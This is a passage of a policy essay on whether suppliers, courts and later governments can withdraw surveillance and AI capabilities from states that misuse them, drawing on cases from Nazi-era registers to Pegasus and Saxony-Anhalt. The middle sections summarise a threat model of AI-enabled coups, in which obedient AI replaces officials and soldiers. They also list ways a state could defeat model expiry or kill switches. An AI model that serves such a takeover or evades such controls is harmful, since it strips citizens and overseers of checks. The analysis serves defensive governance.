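People also remember these cases because they went badly. Seltzer and Anderson list ten documented episodes in which officials misused population data or tried to, six of them from the Holocaust, and acknowledge that their cases may not be representative. Nobody has compiled a list of registries that passed between governments without harm. It would be much longer, since the Nordic countries alone have kept population registers through dozens of changes of government. Ten bad outcomes would be a rate of 20% in 50 dangerous handovers, but 1% in 1,000. So the cases show that misuse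 can happen, but they don't provide a value for *m*, the chance that a government inclined to misuse a capability does so.

A register can also survive a hostile takeover without much effect. When Germany occupied Denmark in 1940, Danish municipalities had kept population registers since the 1920s. But the Danish government stayed in office until 1943 and refused to single out Jews. When the Germans planned a mass arrest that October, somebody leaked the date, and more than 7,000 of Denmark's roughly 7,800 Jews escaped by sea to Sweden. Officials, neighbours and the nearness of a neutral country mattered far more than the state of the registers.

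On the other hand, a registry that has done no harm so far may do some later. In the 1930s, Belgian colonial officials used a population register in Rwanda to fix who counted as Hutu and who as Tutsi, and favoured the Tutsi. They switched their support to the Hutu in 1959, and the register continued through independence in 1962. In 1994 the organisers of the genocide of the Tutsi used it to plan killings, though Seltzer and Anderson say researchers have yet to work out its role in detail. Just after independence, an observer could have listed it among the registries that had survived a change of rulers. Some misuse also goes undiscovered, as the American bureau's list of 79 names did for more than 60 years.

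The Dutch, American and Rwandan victims were mostly not political opponents, so these persecutions, though terrible, fall outside the third premise's definition of misuse. They give suppliers a broader reason for concern, because a government can also use records against people who have never opposed it, and ancestry is harder to hide than an opinion.

### What AI changes

In these cases the new rulers needed many people to make the records useful, and some of those people cheated or refused. Outsiders could also attack the records. One Dutch resistance group forged identity papers, and a check against Amsterdam's population register could expose their forgeries. On 27 March 1943 nine of its members dressed as policemen, overpowered the register's guards and set off explosives among the cards. The fire destroyed only 15% of the data, according to Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks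 the population register of Amsterdam*, but the archive was unusable for a long time, and civil servants in contact with the resistance used the confusion to insert false entries. TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam* lists the twelve people the Germans shot for the attack.

An attack of this kind would achieve less today, even without AI, because the state would keep copies elsewhere. False identities would also be harder to sustain. A forged card in 1943 had to match one register, but a false identity in linked databases needs a matching history of taxes, addresses and medical appointments, and software can search for people who lack one.

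In Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write that even dictators have always relied on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of all these people while obeying one person or a small group. In one of their scenarios, a popular president deploys AI throughout the government and requires it to put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign in protest, but this makes no difference because the AI already does their jobs. Strikes would fail for the same reason.

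In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described a military coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the soldiers returned power to a more democratic government, because the country couldn't function without everyone else's cooperation. Rulers with capable enough AI might not need that cooperation. He also thinks a loyal minority could be enough for a coup. For example, a tenth of an automated army could succeed if the rest were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

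Tokson (2025) applies similar reasoning to the police in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*. His example is South Korea in December 2024, when the president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors, and the soldiers didn't fire. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle, he pointed it at her, then backed off when she asked whether he was ashamed. Tokson argues that a machine would follow its orders and wouldn't later tell anyone what it had seen.

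Partial automation weakens the check that reluctant officials provide long before machines can do every job. Suppose that searching a population's records for critics takes 2,000 clerks, and the government employs that many but only 600 are willing to do it. It can then do less than a third of the work. If AI cuts the number needed to 200, the government has three times as many willing clerks as it needs and can leave everyone else out. Reading and matching records is also among the easier work to automate.

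However, human refusal was a weak check in most of these cases. Nearly every Dutch municipality and official carried out the 1941 registration. Croes found that Jews were no less likely to survive where the occupiers had installed a pro-German mayor, which suggests that the ordinary mayors offered little protection. Seltzer and Anderson think that twentieth-century statisticians who helped persecutors acted more from professional zeal and career opportunism than from ideology or fear. If people seldom refuse, replacing them with machines removes less of a check than the theory implies.

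But refusal did save lives in some places. In the province of Utrecht, a branch of the local detective force was mainly responsible for hunting hidden Jews, under loose German supervision. The detectives let many people go, sometimes for money, and Croes thinks that the late start of the hunt there contributed to the province's high survival rate. A system that flagged every suspicious address and recorded what the detective did about it would have made it harder for them to let people go.

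Software could replace much of what Lentz's clerks did, but the detectives' work would be the slowest to automate because somebody still has to make the arrests. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say that robots could eventually replace soldiers too. They were writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as cyberattack and weapons design, which they said was far beyond the systems of April 2025.

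AI doesn't have to be obedient either. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect developers and governments to face pressure to build systems that follow the law, and they propose rules for doing so. A model trained to refuse illegal orders would refuse them in every office at once, which no civil service has ever done. But whoever controls the weights can retrain the model, so this protection is strongest when the state uses a hosted model and weakest when it holds its own copy.

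Automated systems also need people to run them. A ruler who depends on 20 engineers instead of 2,000 clerks has fewer people to win over, but each can do far more damage. A clerk in Amsterdam could falsify a few cards at a time, while an engineer with the right permissions could corrupt an entire matching system and make the fault look accidental. Whether engineers can replace the check that clerks provided depends on whether AI can also take over the engineers' work, including watching for sabotage.

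## Whether a supplier can take a capability back

A government can dismiss clerks and engineers who refuse its orders, but not a company in another country. A supplier that controls its product can also shut it off in every office at once. The supplier has to meet four conditions to use that power against misuse.

1. Knowledge: it learns of the misuse while stopping would still help.
2. Right: its contract lets it stop.
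3. Means: it can make the system stop working, or at least work much worse.
4. Willingness: it accepts losing the customer.

A supplier can withdraw a capability only if all four conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the supplier succeeds about 41% of the time. A perfect off switch would make the third condition certain but raise the chance of success only to 51%. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic lacked knowledge and means because it could not see or disable Claude on the classified networks.

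### Microsoft and the Israeli phone archive

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service since 2022. The system took in millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank and let officers replay and analyse them, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026). Intelligence sources said the army had used the calls to prepare airstrikes. Benjamin Netanyahu's government inherited the archive from the previous coalition at the end of 2022. Surveillance of people under occupation falls largely outside the third premise's definition of misuse, but a supplier would face the same practical problems in withdrawing its service from a government that spied on its opponents.

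Microsoft had already announced in May 2025, after an internal review and interviews with dozens of employees, that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft (2025) added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in clouds that other companies ran.

After the Guardian's article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The lawyers worked from Microsoft's own accounts, emails and internal documents, again without opening the ministry's files. They found evidence supporting parts of the article, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the newspaper, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

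Cloud companies have good reasons to promise not to read their customers' files. Reading them to check on customers would itself be surveillance, and few hospitals or banks would use a company that did it. But a company that keeps this promise has to rely on journalists and leakers to learn of misuse.

Some of Microsoft's ignorance may have started inside the company. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that headquarters had investigated whether the Israeli subsidiary was open about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems, and that the subsidiary's head was leaving. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft doesn't mention his departure but promises to review how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. An employee with clearance to work on a secret project may not be free to describe it to headquarters.

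Microsoft could withdraw its services with little trouble, because its standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians and it ran the servers. It took about three years to learn of the archive, but acted much faster once it knew. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Smith told staff that the company had disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions. Microsoft reviewed the decision with the ministry and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms.

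A supplier's willingness to take a capability back is harder to judge. Semafor's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military unit from cloud services* called the move extraordinary, given the company's decades of work with the Israeli military. Employees had been protesting, and The New Arab reported that a dozen had lost their jobs or been arrested. Globes reported that the use of European servers exposed Microsoft to legal risk in Europe. But the ministry remained a customer, and Smith said the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Because Microsoft gave up only part of the account, the case is a weaker test of willingness than giving up all of it would have been.

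The unit seems to have kept its recordings. According to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, up to 8,000 terabytes left the Dutch data centre soon after the article appeared, which was apparently before Microsoft disabled anything. Sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli army nor Amazon commented. To keep the archive in place, Microsoft would have had to lock a state out of its own files because of a newspaper report, a far more aggressive step than ending a subscription.

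Amazon would also have less freedom to act than Microsoft had. Amazon and Google supply the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* reports that the contract forbids both companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. A state that expects a dispute can thus get a supplier to give up its right to withdraw service in advance. The digital rights group EFF wants both companies to commit to suspending services wherever there is a credible risk of serious harm, without waiting for proof. If the report is accurate, they might have to break the contract to do so.

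### Spyware with a kill switch

Few companies have as much formal power over their government clients as NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, which extracts messages and other data from a target's smartphone. In 2021 NSO had 60 customers in 40 countries, all of them state agencies. Its contracts limit the use of Pegasus to investigating terrorism and serious crime, and let the company suspend a customer that breaks the rules. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2023) describes a "kill switch" that lets the company remotely shut down a customer's system and disconnect it from every infected phone, and the customer can't restart it.

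NSO also reassesses its clients every year, or sooner if circumstances change. It scores each country using published indices of human rights, the rule of law and corruption. It says it has dropped some customers with valid export licences after spotting new political or human rights risks. This is close to what suppliers should do, according to the argument about later governments. But the minimum score is now only 25, while countries scoring above 60 were in the best group under the 2021 scheme. A democracy could therefore lose more than half its score and still qualify, probably with extra conditions.

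NSO's reports give these figures for misuse cases.

| Period | Reports or allegations | Investigations | Customers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| 2021 to 2023 | 39 | 19 | 6, suspended or terminated |
| 2024 | Not stated | 3 | 1 |

NSO says it lost $57 million in revenue by cutting off the six customers, so it was willing to give up some business. It also needed to repair its reputation, because the US government had blacklisted it in 2021. Its American lawyers sent the 2023 report to a congressional office as lobbying material. The 2024 figures come from *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*, which notes that the company's next report, in January 2026, gave no comparable numbers.

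NSO's weakness is its limited knowledge of how customers use Pegasus. It says it can't see in real time whom they target. Pegasus keeps a log that customers can't alter, but NSO reads it only with the customer's permission, though it can suspend a customer that refuses to cooperate. Most allegations of misuse come from journalists and human rights groups. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021) claims that such allegations were less than 0.5% of the uses of Pegasus over three years. But people seldom discover that their phone is infected, so the figure reflects how rarely anyone complains and is weak evidence of how often agencies misuse the product.

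Outside investigators keep finding abuses. Amnesty International found in February 2025 that somebody had used Pegasus against two Serbian journalists, and The Record notes that this was Amnesty's third such finding about Serbian civil society in two years. NSO doesn't name its customers, so outsiders can't check whether it cuts off the agencies that investigators expose. In *Ruling against NSO Group in Whatsapp case a "momentous win"* (2025), Amnesty International accuses the surveillance industry of failing to act on years of evidence. *Litigating Commercial Spyware* (2026) finds that neither national regulation nor international norms have meaningfully constrained spyware companies.

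Court records also suggest that NSO can see more than it claims. The messaging service WhatsApp, whose servers had carried the infections, sued NSO, and filings in the case showed that NSO had leased a server. According to Just Security, WhatsApp says NSO used that server for more than 700 messages sent to install Pegasus. That seems inconsistent with NSO's position that it only licenses Pegasus and doesn't operate it.

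The kill switch also can't recover messages that a customer has already copied. NSO's standard contract lists deletion as a possible remedy, but the customer would have to delete them. NSO concedes "obvious and serious limits" to what a private company can enforce against a sovereign state.

### What fighter aircraft show about timing

Arms exporters have faced this problem for much longer, though in their case a government usually makes the decision. In the 1970s the Shah's Iran ordered 80 F-14 fighters, among the most advanced American aircraft of the time, and had received 79 by the 1979 revolution. The United States knew that the government had changed and was free to stop its support. Once Iranian militants had taken American diplomats hostage, it also had no relationship left to protect. But it could not take the aircraft back, because they were in Iran.

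After Iran's 1979 revolution, the United States could only cut off spare parts, missiles and technical help for the 79 F-14s it had delivered. Iran stripped some aircraft to keep others flying, learned to make parts itself and bought other parts through smugglers. Its F-14s fought through the eight-year war with Iraq. The US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, and Congress later barred the Pentagon from selling leftover parts, so that they wouldn't reach Iran. In June 2025, 46 years after the revolution, Israel said it had destroyed two F-14s on the ground in Tehran. The embargo did reduce the fleet. Outside estimates of how many aircraft could fly at once vary widely, but all are well below 79.

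Turkey got much less from the F-35, a newer American fighter. It had joined the programme as a partner and planned to buy about 100 aircraft, but it also bought a Russian air defence system, which the United States feared would help Russia learn to detect the F-35. The first Russian equipment arrived in July 2019, and within days Washington removed Turkey from the programme. Turkish pilots were already training on the first few jets in Arizona, but no jet ever reached Turkey, and the US Air Force later bought eight of the aircraft built for Turkey. The removal was also expensive for the United States, because Turkish companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts and the Pentagon expected to spend at least $500 million moving that work elsewhere.

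The United States had the knowledge, the right and the willingness to act in both cases. The outcomes differed because it decided before the aircraft were delivered to Turkey but after they were delivered to Iran. Turkey was refused the aircraft and never got the capability. Iran, without support, slowly lost part of its fleet but still had some of the aircraft four decades later.

The United States could partly take back the capability it gave allies by selling them F-35s. They rely on it for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the jet recognise enemy radars. When Europeans worried in March 2025 that Washington could disable their jets, the Pentagon replied that the F-35 has no kill switch. Even if that is true, a jet without current data and parts would still fly but become steadily less useful against a modern opponent.

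An isolated AI model is in some ways harder to withdraw than an F-14. An embargo on parts works because aircraft wear out, but a state can copy model weights to new servers when the old ones fail. Under hosted access, the supplier keeps the model and can withhold it at any point in the contract, as the United States withheld Turkey's jets.

### Building in an expiry date

A supplier could avoid choosing between hosting a model and handing it over outright by building in an expiry date, so that the model stops working unless somebody renews it. The supplier could then let the model expire instead of having to get into a hostile network to disable it. There are four main ways to do this.

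| Method | Status in October 2026 | Can it work on an isolated network? | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access that lapses | In ordinary use | No | Change supplier |
| Licence key with an end date | In ordinary use for business software | Yes | Remove the check from the software |
| Weights that run only on approved hardware | On sale, mainly to prevent theft | Yes | Extract the secret keys from the hardware |
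| Chips that need authorisation to run | Proposed | Yes | Use older or foreign chips |

A licence key is a small file with an end date and a digital signature that only the supplier can produce. The software checks the file at startup and stops working after the end date. The supplier can renew the licence without a network connection, because somebody can bring in a new file on a disk. But the state controls the machine, so it can set back the clock or have engineers remove the check. If the state can read the model's weights, it can run them with other software.

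A supplier can make a model harder to keep using without permission by locking its weights to approved hardware. The supplier encrypts the weights, and a protected area of the processor produces signed proof of which chip it is and what software it is running. A key server releases the decryption key only if the proof is correct. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, builds this protection into its data-centre products, and Google has used it to offer its Gemini models on customers' own premises. If the keys last only a few months, access ends unless the supplier renews them. However, a state trying to break the lock would have physical access to the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with such access to a server could extract secret keys that this kind of protection relies on, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

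Under the fourth method, the chip itself would need a licence. It would count its calculations and slow down or stop when it used up its allowance, until its owner loaded a new licence made for that chip. This is the only one of the four methods that would also stop openly published weights or a rival's model, because it works whatever model the chip is running. It would have no effect on the millions of AI chips already sold. It would also give the power to switch off the system to the chipmaker and its home government, not to the model's developer. The closest bill in Congress is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exported chips to verify their location. Nvidia said that August that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any.

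Military customers have good reasons to object to all four. A system that needs renewing can fail because a courier is late, a supplier goes bankrupt, an enemy breaks into the licence server or someone makes an honest mistake. In December 2018 a digital certificate expired in equipment that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to the British phone network O2, and millions of customers lost mobile data for most of a day. A similar failure could cause a commander to lose a battle. The Pentagon spent months worrying about a switch in Claude that nobody found, so it would be very unlikely to agree to a real one.

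Longer licences reduce this danger, but they also weaken the protection against misuse. If a licence lasts a year and a government turns to misuse at a random point within it, the system keeps running for another six months on average. With monthly renewal, that falls to about two weeks, but the customer needs the supplier to renew the licence twelve times a year. Monthly renewal would suit a search tool used by domestic police much better than a missile defence system, since police can work without the tool for a few days.

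### Who controls the off switch

A supplier's power to shut off a capability only helps if the supplier has better judgement than the government it restrains, and nobody elects suppliers. In discussing the Microsoft case, Lawfare observes that governments' reliance on technology companies gives those companies a new practical ability to regulate state surveillance, along with new responsibilities. Few people would want a company's executives to be able to cut off a democracy's intelligence service because the company's new owner dislikes that country's foreign policy.

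The argument about later governments also applies to suppliers. Companies change owners and chief executives, and their home countries change governments. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers, including those in allied democracies. Neither Anthropic nor those customers had chosen this. A democracy that lets an American company keep an off switch is trusting every future American government as well as the company.

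In March 2025, the Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. The satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian users' access to an imagery service. Ukraine hadn't misused the intelligence or the imagery. It was a democracy under attack, and Amodei names it as one of his two most urgent reasons for supplying AI to democracies.

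Governments and public bodies now cite such episodes when they choose their own systems. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not suspended services to the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. France's armed forces ministry has an agreement to use models from the French company Mistral on infrastructure that France controls. China, though not a democracy, has the same worry. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the company's chips, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features.

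Building a national system doesn't always remove dependence on foreign suppliers. After losing access to the F-35, Turkey continued developing its own fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024 with American engines. A state that trains its own AI model may still need foreign chips, though no developer can refuse it service.

An off switch may therefore fail with the customers for whom it matters most. A government that expects to break the terms has the strongest reason to insist on a contract like the one reported for Project Nimbus, or to use open weights. Governments that accept the switch will tend to be those that least expect to be cut off. Some of them will be honest governments with bad successors, as in the argument about later governments. The switch is still useful in that case, as long as the successor inherits the dependence on the supplier and needs time to find a substitute.

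The objections are weaker when the switch covers less. Microsoft ended particular subscriptions but kept helping to defend Israeli networks, so it could stop supporting surveillance of civilians without withdrawing Israel's protection from foreign hackers. A supplier could also keep only the power to refuse renewals or new versions, as any seller may, and leave alone what the state has already installed. With hosted access, though, refusing to continue the service is the same as switching it off.

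## Removal by later governments, courts and partner states

A new government that inherits a surveillance system can destroy it without a supplier's off switch, because the state runs the servers, signs the contracts and writes the law. A few governments have done so, mostly with systems that hardly anybody had come to depend on.

### Systems that governments dismantled

Britain's Labour government passed the Identity Cards Act in 2006. The act set up a National Identity Register, which ministers meant to fill with the fingerprints, photographs and address histories of most adults. The government began selling the cards in Manchester in late 2009, and about 15,000 people had one when Labour lost power in May 2010. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who had both promised to scrap the scheme, formed the next government together. Their repeal act became law that December and gave ministers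 two months to destroy the register. In February 2011 contractors wiped and shredded about 500 hard disks and 100 backup tapes.

No bank, hospital or police force yet relied on the UK identity card, so nobody lobbied to keep it. Labour had already spent roughly £250 million on the programme, but continuing would not have recovered that money, and cancelling avoided further spending. The coalition cancelled the card but kept the equivalent biometric cards for foreign residents, who had far less political influence. Another Labour government proposed a digital identity scheme in 2025.

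The coalition that ended the tiny identity register also ended ContactPoint, a very large database. It listed all 11 million children in England, with their addresses, schools and the professionals who worked with them, so that a teacher and a social worker worried about the same child could find each other. It had cost £224 million to set up. Ministers switched it off in August 2010, when most of the 300,000 or more staff meant to use it still had no access.

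The NSA had collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk since 2001, including who called whom, when and for how long. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, a federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the statute used to justify the programme had never authorised bulk collection. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act a few weeks later, by 338 votes to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. Under the Act, from that November the phone companies kept the records and the NSA had to request those connected to a particular number.

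Even the narrower programme collected 534 million records from 40 targets in 2017. In 2018 the NSA found that companies had sent it records it had no right to hold, and began deleting everything collected under the new system. It had stopped using the programme by early 2019, and Congress let the legal authority lapse in March 2020. The watchdog calculated that four years of the narrower programme had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have. NSA officials did not fight hard to keep a tool they had used sparingly. In 2012, when the agency still held everyone's records, it had searched them for fewer than 300 numbers. The agency also had other sources of data. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden published letters confirming that the NSA buys records of Americans' internet use from commercial brokers without a warrant.

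Israel, home of the company that makes the Pegasus spyware, seems to have acted against its use in Poland before any Polish government did. A Polish anti-corruption agency bought Pegasus in 2017, under the Law and Justice party, partly with 25 million zlotys from a fund for crime victims. Prosecutors later found that three agencies had targeted 578 people with it between 2017 and 2022. One was Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's campaign in the 2019 parliamentary election. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that his phone was hacked 33 times that year. Law and Justice has denied using the software against the opposition. In late 2021, Israel reportedly removed Poland from the list of countries to which its companies could sell such tools, and the number of targets fell from 162 that year to nine in 2022.

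When Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023, there was little left to switch off, so it set out to discover what had happened and who was responsible. Parliament opened an inquiry in January 2024, and the prosecutor general published the figures that April and began notifying targets. In September 2024 the Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges the previous majority had chosen, ruled that the inquiry was unconstitutional, but the committee continued its work. Zbigniew Ziobro, the justice minister whose department ran the fund, testified only in September 2025, after police brought him in, and in January 2026 he announced that Hungary had granted him asylum. The legal power to conduct surveillance had also outlasted the software, and in May 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Polish law gave people too little protection against secret surveillance.

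Hungary had also bought Pegasus, as a ruling-party MP confirmed in November 2021. Two months later the national data protection authority concluded that officials had used it lawfully, partly because Hungarian law lets the justice minister, rather than a judge, approve surveillance on national security grounds. The European Court of Human Rights had found in 2016 that this violated the right to privacy, but Viktor Orbán's government left the law in place. Orbán lost the election of April 2026. His successors can open the files, as the Poles did, but they also gain the power to sign the warrants, which gives them a reason to delay changing the law.

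| System | People covered | Who relied on it | Known cost | Who ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British identity register | About 15,000 | Almost nobody | About £250 million | A new government, both of whose parties had opposed it | Cards for foreign residents |
| ContactPoint | 11 million children | Staff in an early rollout | £224 million to set up | The same government | Records in schools and councils |
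| US phone records | Many millions of callers | A small part of the NSA | $100 million for the narrower version | Congress, across parties, and then the NSA | Other collection and bought data |
| Polish Pegasus | 578 targets | Three agencies | At least 25 million zlotys | Reportedly Israel, before the election | The surveillance law |

Size and cost did little to protect these systems. Public support for removal helped in Britain and the United States, but the number of officials who would miss the system seems to matter more. The Polish agencies probably would have missed theirs, but the pressure to remove it came from abroad. Four cases can't establish a rule, especially when people remember them because something ended, but systems that police or intelligence officers use every day have fared very differently.

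### Rulings and deadlines that left systems running

On 16 February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the provisions allowing automated police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional. Police in Hesse had used HessenData, a platform of the kind Palantir sells, since 2017 and ran about 14,000 searches a year on it. The court accepted that police may combine and analyse records they already hold. But it found that automated analysis is a new intrusion in its own right, because it can turn scattered entries about suspects, witnesses and victims into a profile.

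The court therefore required stronger justification for broader kinds of analysis. If software may search almost any data in almost any way, police need signs of a specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. Lawmakers can set a lower threshold if they limit the data and the kinds of analysis. Hesse's law had let police run open-ended analyses to prevent any offence on a long list.

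The court voided Hamburg's provision immediately, but the police there had not begun to use it. It left Hesse's provision in force, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023, so that detectives would not lose the system overnight. The state parliament rewrote the provision that summer, and police kept using HessenData. Civil liberties lawyers have since challenged the new version as well. Bavaria's police started using a Palantir system in 2024, after the ruling. The federal government's *Möglicher Einsatz der Datenanalyse-Software Palantir „Gotham“ durch deutsche Nachrichtendienste* (2026), a reply to questions from opposition MPs, mentions it alongside HessenData and a system in North Rhine-Westphalia. The government treats the 2023 judgment as the standard that any such system must meet.

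The ruling thus became a guide for drafting the statute. This offers some protection, because a later government that wanted to search for its critics would have to change the statute or break it, and either would leave evidence. But the judges did not order the records separated, and a state that has combined its records can change the search rules in one parliamentary session.

In the United States, Congress gave Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act an expiry date. The section lets the NSA collect messages from American companies without an individual warrant when the target is a foreigner abroad. Messages that Americans send to those targets go into the same database, which the FBI can search. Congress passed the section in 2008, renewed it in 2012 and 2018, extended it briefly at the end of 2023 and renewed it for two years in April 2024. The number of NSA targets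 under the section grew from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 292,000 in 2024.

Congress passed the renewals despite documented abuse. A court opinion released in 2023 described FBI searches for 133 people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020 and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. These searches come close to misuse as defined here, even if they resulted from agents' carelessness rather than a plan. In April 2024, an amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The final act tightened the FBI's rules but also widened the range of companies the government can compel to help. Searches about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024.

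Officials could point to the constant use of Section 702, which the phone records programme never had. By the intelligence agencies' own count, 59% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2022 drew on Section 702. A deadline forces a debate, but legislators tend to renew the programme when told that the briefing will lose this intelligence. Missing the deadline wouldn't end collection immediately either, because a court certifies the programme for up to a year at a time and an existing certification can remain in force until it expires. The 2024 renewal set the next deadline for April 2026.

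Critics also tend to change their minds when they reach office. Tulsi Gabbard introduced a bill to repeal Section 702 as a congresswoman in 2020. When she sought confirmation as director of national intelligence in January 2025, she said she now supported Section 702, citing the new safeguards. Her reasons may have been sincere, but she became a defender of the programme just as she was about to oversee it.

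### The Saxony-Anhalt case

In Germany, politicians have tried to limit a capability after an election but before a possible handover of power. Alternative for Germany (AfD), a nationalist party that has never governed a German state, won 43.8% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September 2026, more than double its 2021 share. It holds 39 of the 83 seats. The Christian Democrats (CDU) hold 15, the Left, the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens hold 24 between them, and the BSW, a party that split from the Left, holds five, according to Berliner Morgenpost's *Ulrich Siegmund*. The previous CDU-led government remains in office as caretaker.

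The state parliament votes by secret ballot on 8 December on Ulrich Siegmund, the AfD's candidate for minister-president, the head of the state government. He needs 42 votes, including at least three from outside his party. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Siegmund und Angern treten an* reports that 14 of the 15 CDU members plan to leave the chamber for the first two ballots and that the BSW will abstain. The Left has nominated Eva von Angern.

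Kirsch and Heymann explain in *Sachsen-Anhalt* that if nobody wins, a second ballot must follow within seven days, and the parliament then has 14 days to decide whether to dissolve itself. If it decides not to, a third ballot follows at once, in which a candidate needs only a simple majority of the votes cast. If the CDU also stayed away from that ballot, the AfD's 39 votes would be enough. Siegmund said in October that he would stand only in the first ballot.

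The police and the state's domestic intelligence service, the Verfassungsschutz, both answer to the interior minister. Siegmund would probably appoint the AfD member Matthias Büttner to that post on the day of Siegmund's own election, according to taz's *Letzte Innenministerkonferenz ohne AfD*. A new minister could replace staff at the service and change its priorities, according to watson's *Verfassungsschutz*. The service has classified the state's AfD as a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation since November 2023, which the party is contesting in court.

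Officials elsewhere worry as much about information leaving the service as about its use within the state. They fear that secrets could reach Russia or the far-right groups under observation, and that informants could be exposed. The newspaper taz also warns that the addresses of left-wing militants might reach people who want to attack them. These are forecasts about a government that doesn't yet exist, made mostly by the AfD's opponents. But in early November one of the AfD's own federal MPs, Stefan Keuter, said the party was well connected with the American and Russian secret services.

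#### What the other governments changed

The interior ministers of Germany's 16 states coordinate police and security policy in a standing conference. It had decided unanimously since 1954, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Innenministerkonferenz* (2026). In late September the ministers agreed by written procedure to require only 13 of the 16 votes, so that one state could not block the rest. The change was easy because unanimity was a custom, with no written rules to amend. It also had limited reach, since Berliner Zeitung's *Innenministerkonferenz schafft Einstimmigkeitsprinzip ab* notes that the conference's decisions are political agreements, which the states or the federal government still have to put into law where necessary.

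The second change concerns NADIS, the database shared by the federal intelligence office and the 16 state services. The law requires these agencies to work together and until now made no exception for a partner they distrust. The intelligence reform that the Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed on 13 November creates one. The wording that the governing coalition put to the committee, given in dpa's *Bundestag* (2026), requires factual indications that cooperation would seriously harm overriding security interests of the federation or a state. If most of the state services agree, the federal office can then limit the duty to cooperate, including access to NADIS. In an emergency it can act alone.

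Thiel (2026), in *Zusammenarbeit unter Vorbehalt*, reports that, as a result, cooperation now continues only if it does not endanger the federation or a state. An AfD government would not automatically be excluded. One state minister told taz that the others would watch whether the officials they know in Saxony-Anhalt lost their jobs or suddenly argued quite differently. The authorities have promised to still pass on warnings of concrete danger, such as preparations for a terrorist attack. Thuringia's interior minister, Georg Maier, had proposed partitioning the database to hide everything on espionage and right-wing extremism, according to dpa-AFX's *AfD sollte Daten zur Spionage-Abwehr nicht einsehen*.

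For the receiving state, NADIS works like hosted access to an AI model. Partners can cut off access in a day, but they can't take back what the state service has already copied, or the names of informants it recruited itself. Thuringia's intelligence chief, Stephan Kramer, therefore suggested moving some informants to another agency in good time.

Austria offers a precedent for partners withdrawing. In 2018, when Herbert Kickl of the right-wing populist Freedom Party was interior minister, police raided the country's domestic intelligence agency and seized material that foreign services had shared with it. Those services then cut back their cooperation, according to dpa-AFX's *Verfassungsschutz wappnet sich für AfD-Regierungsbeteiligung in Sachsen-Anhalt*. This protected later secrets but not the ones they had already lost control of, and it did not affect what Austria could do with its own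 records.

As a last resort, Article 37 of the German constitution lets the federal government force a state to meet its federal obligations, with the consent of the chamber that represents the states. No federal government has ever used this power. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Frei und Hubig*, the federal justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, gave the example of a state that ordered its offices to stop processing citizenship applications. The federal government could then instruct those offices to resume. Quiet misuse of a police database would be much harder to spot than a refusal to process applications.

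#### The AfD's objection

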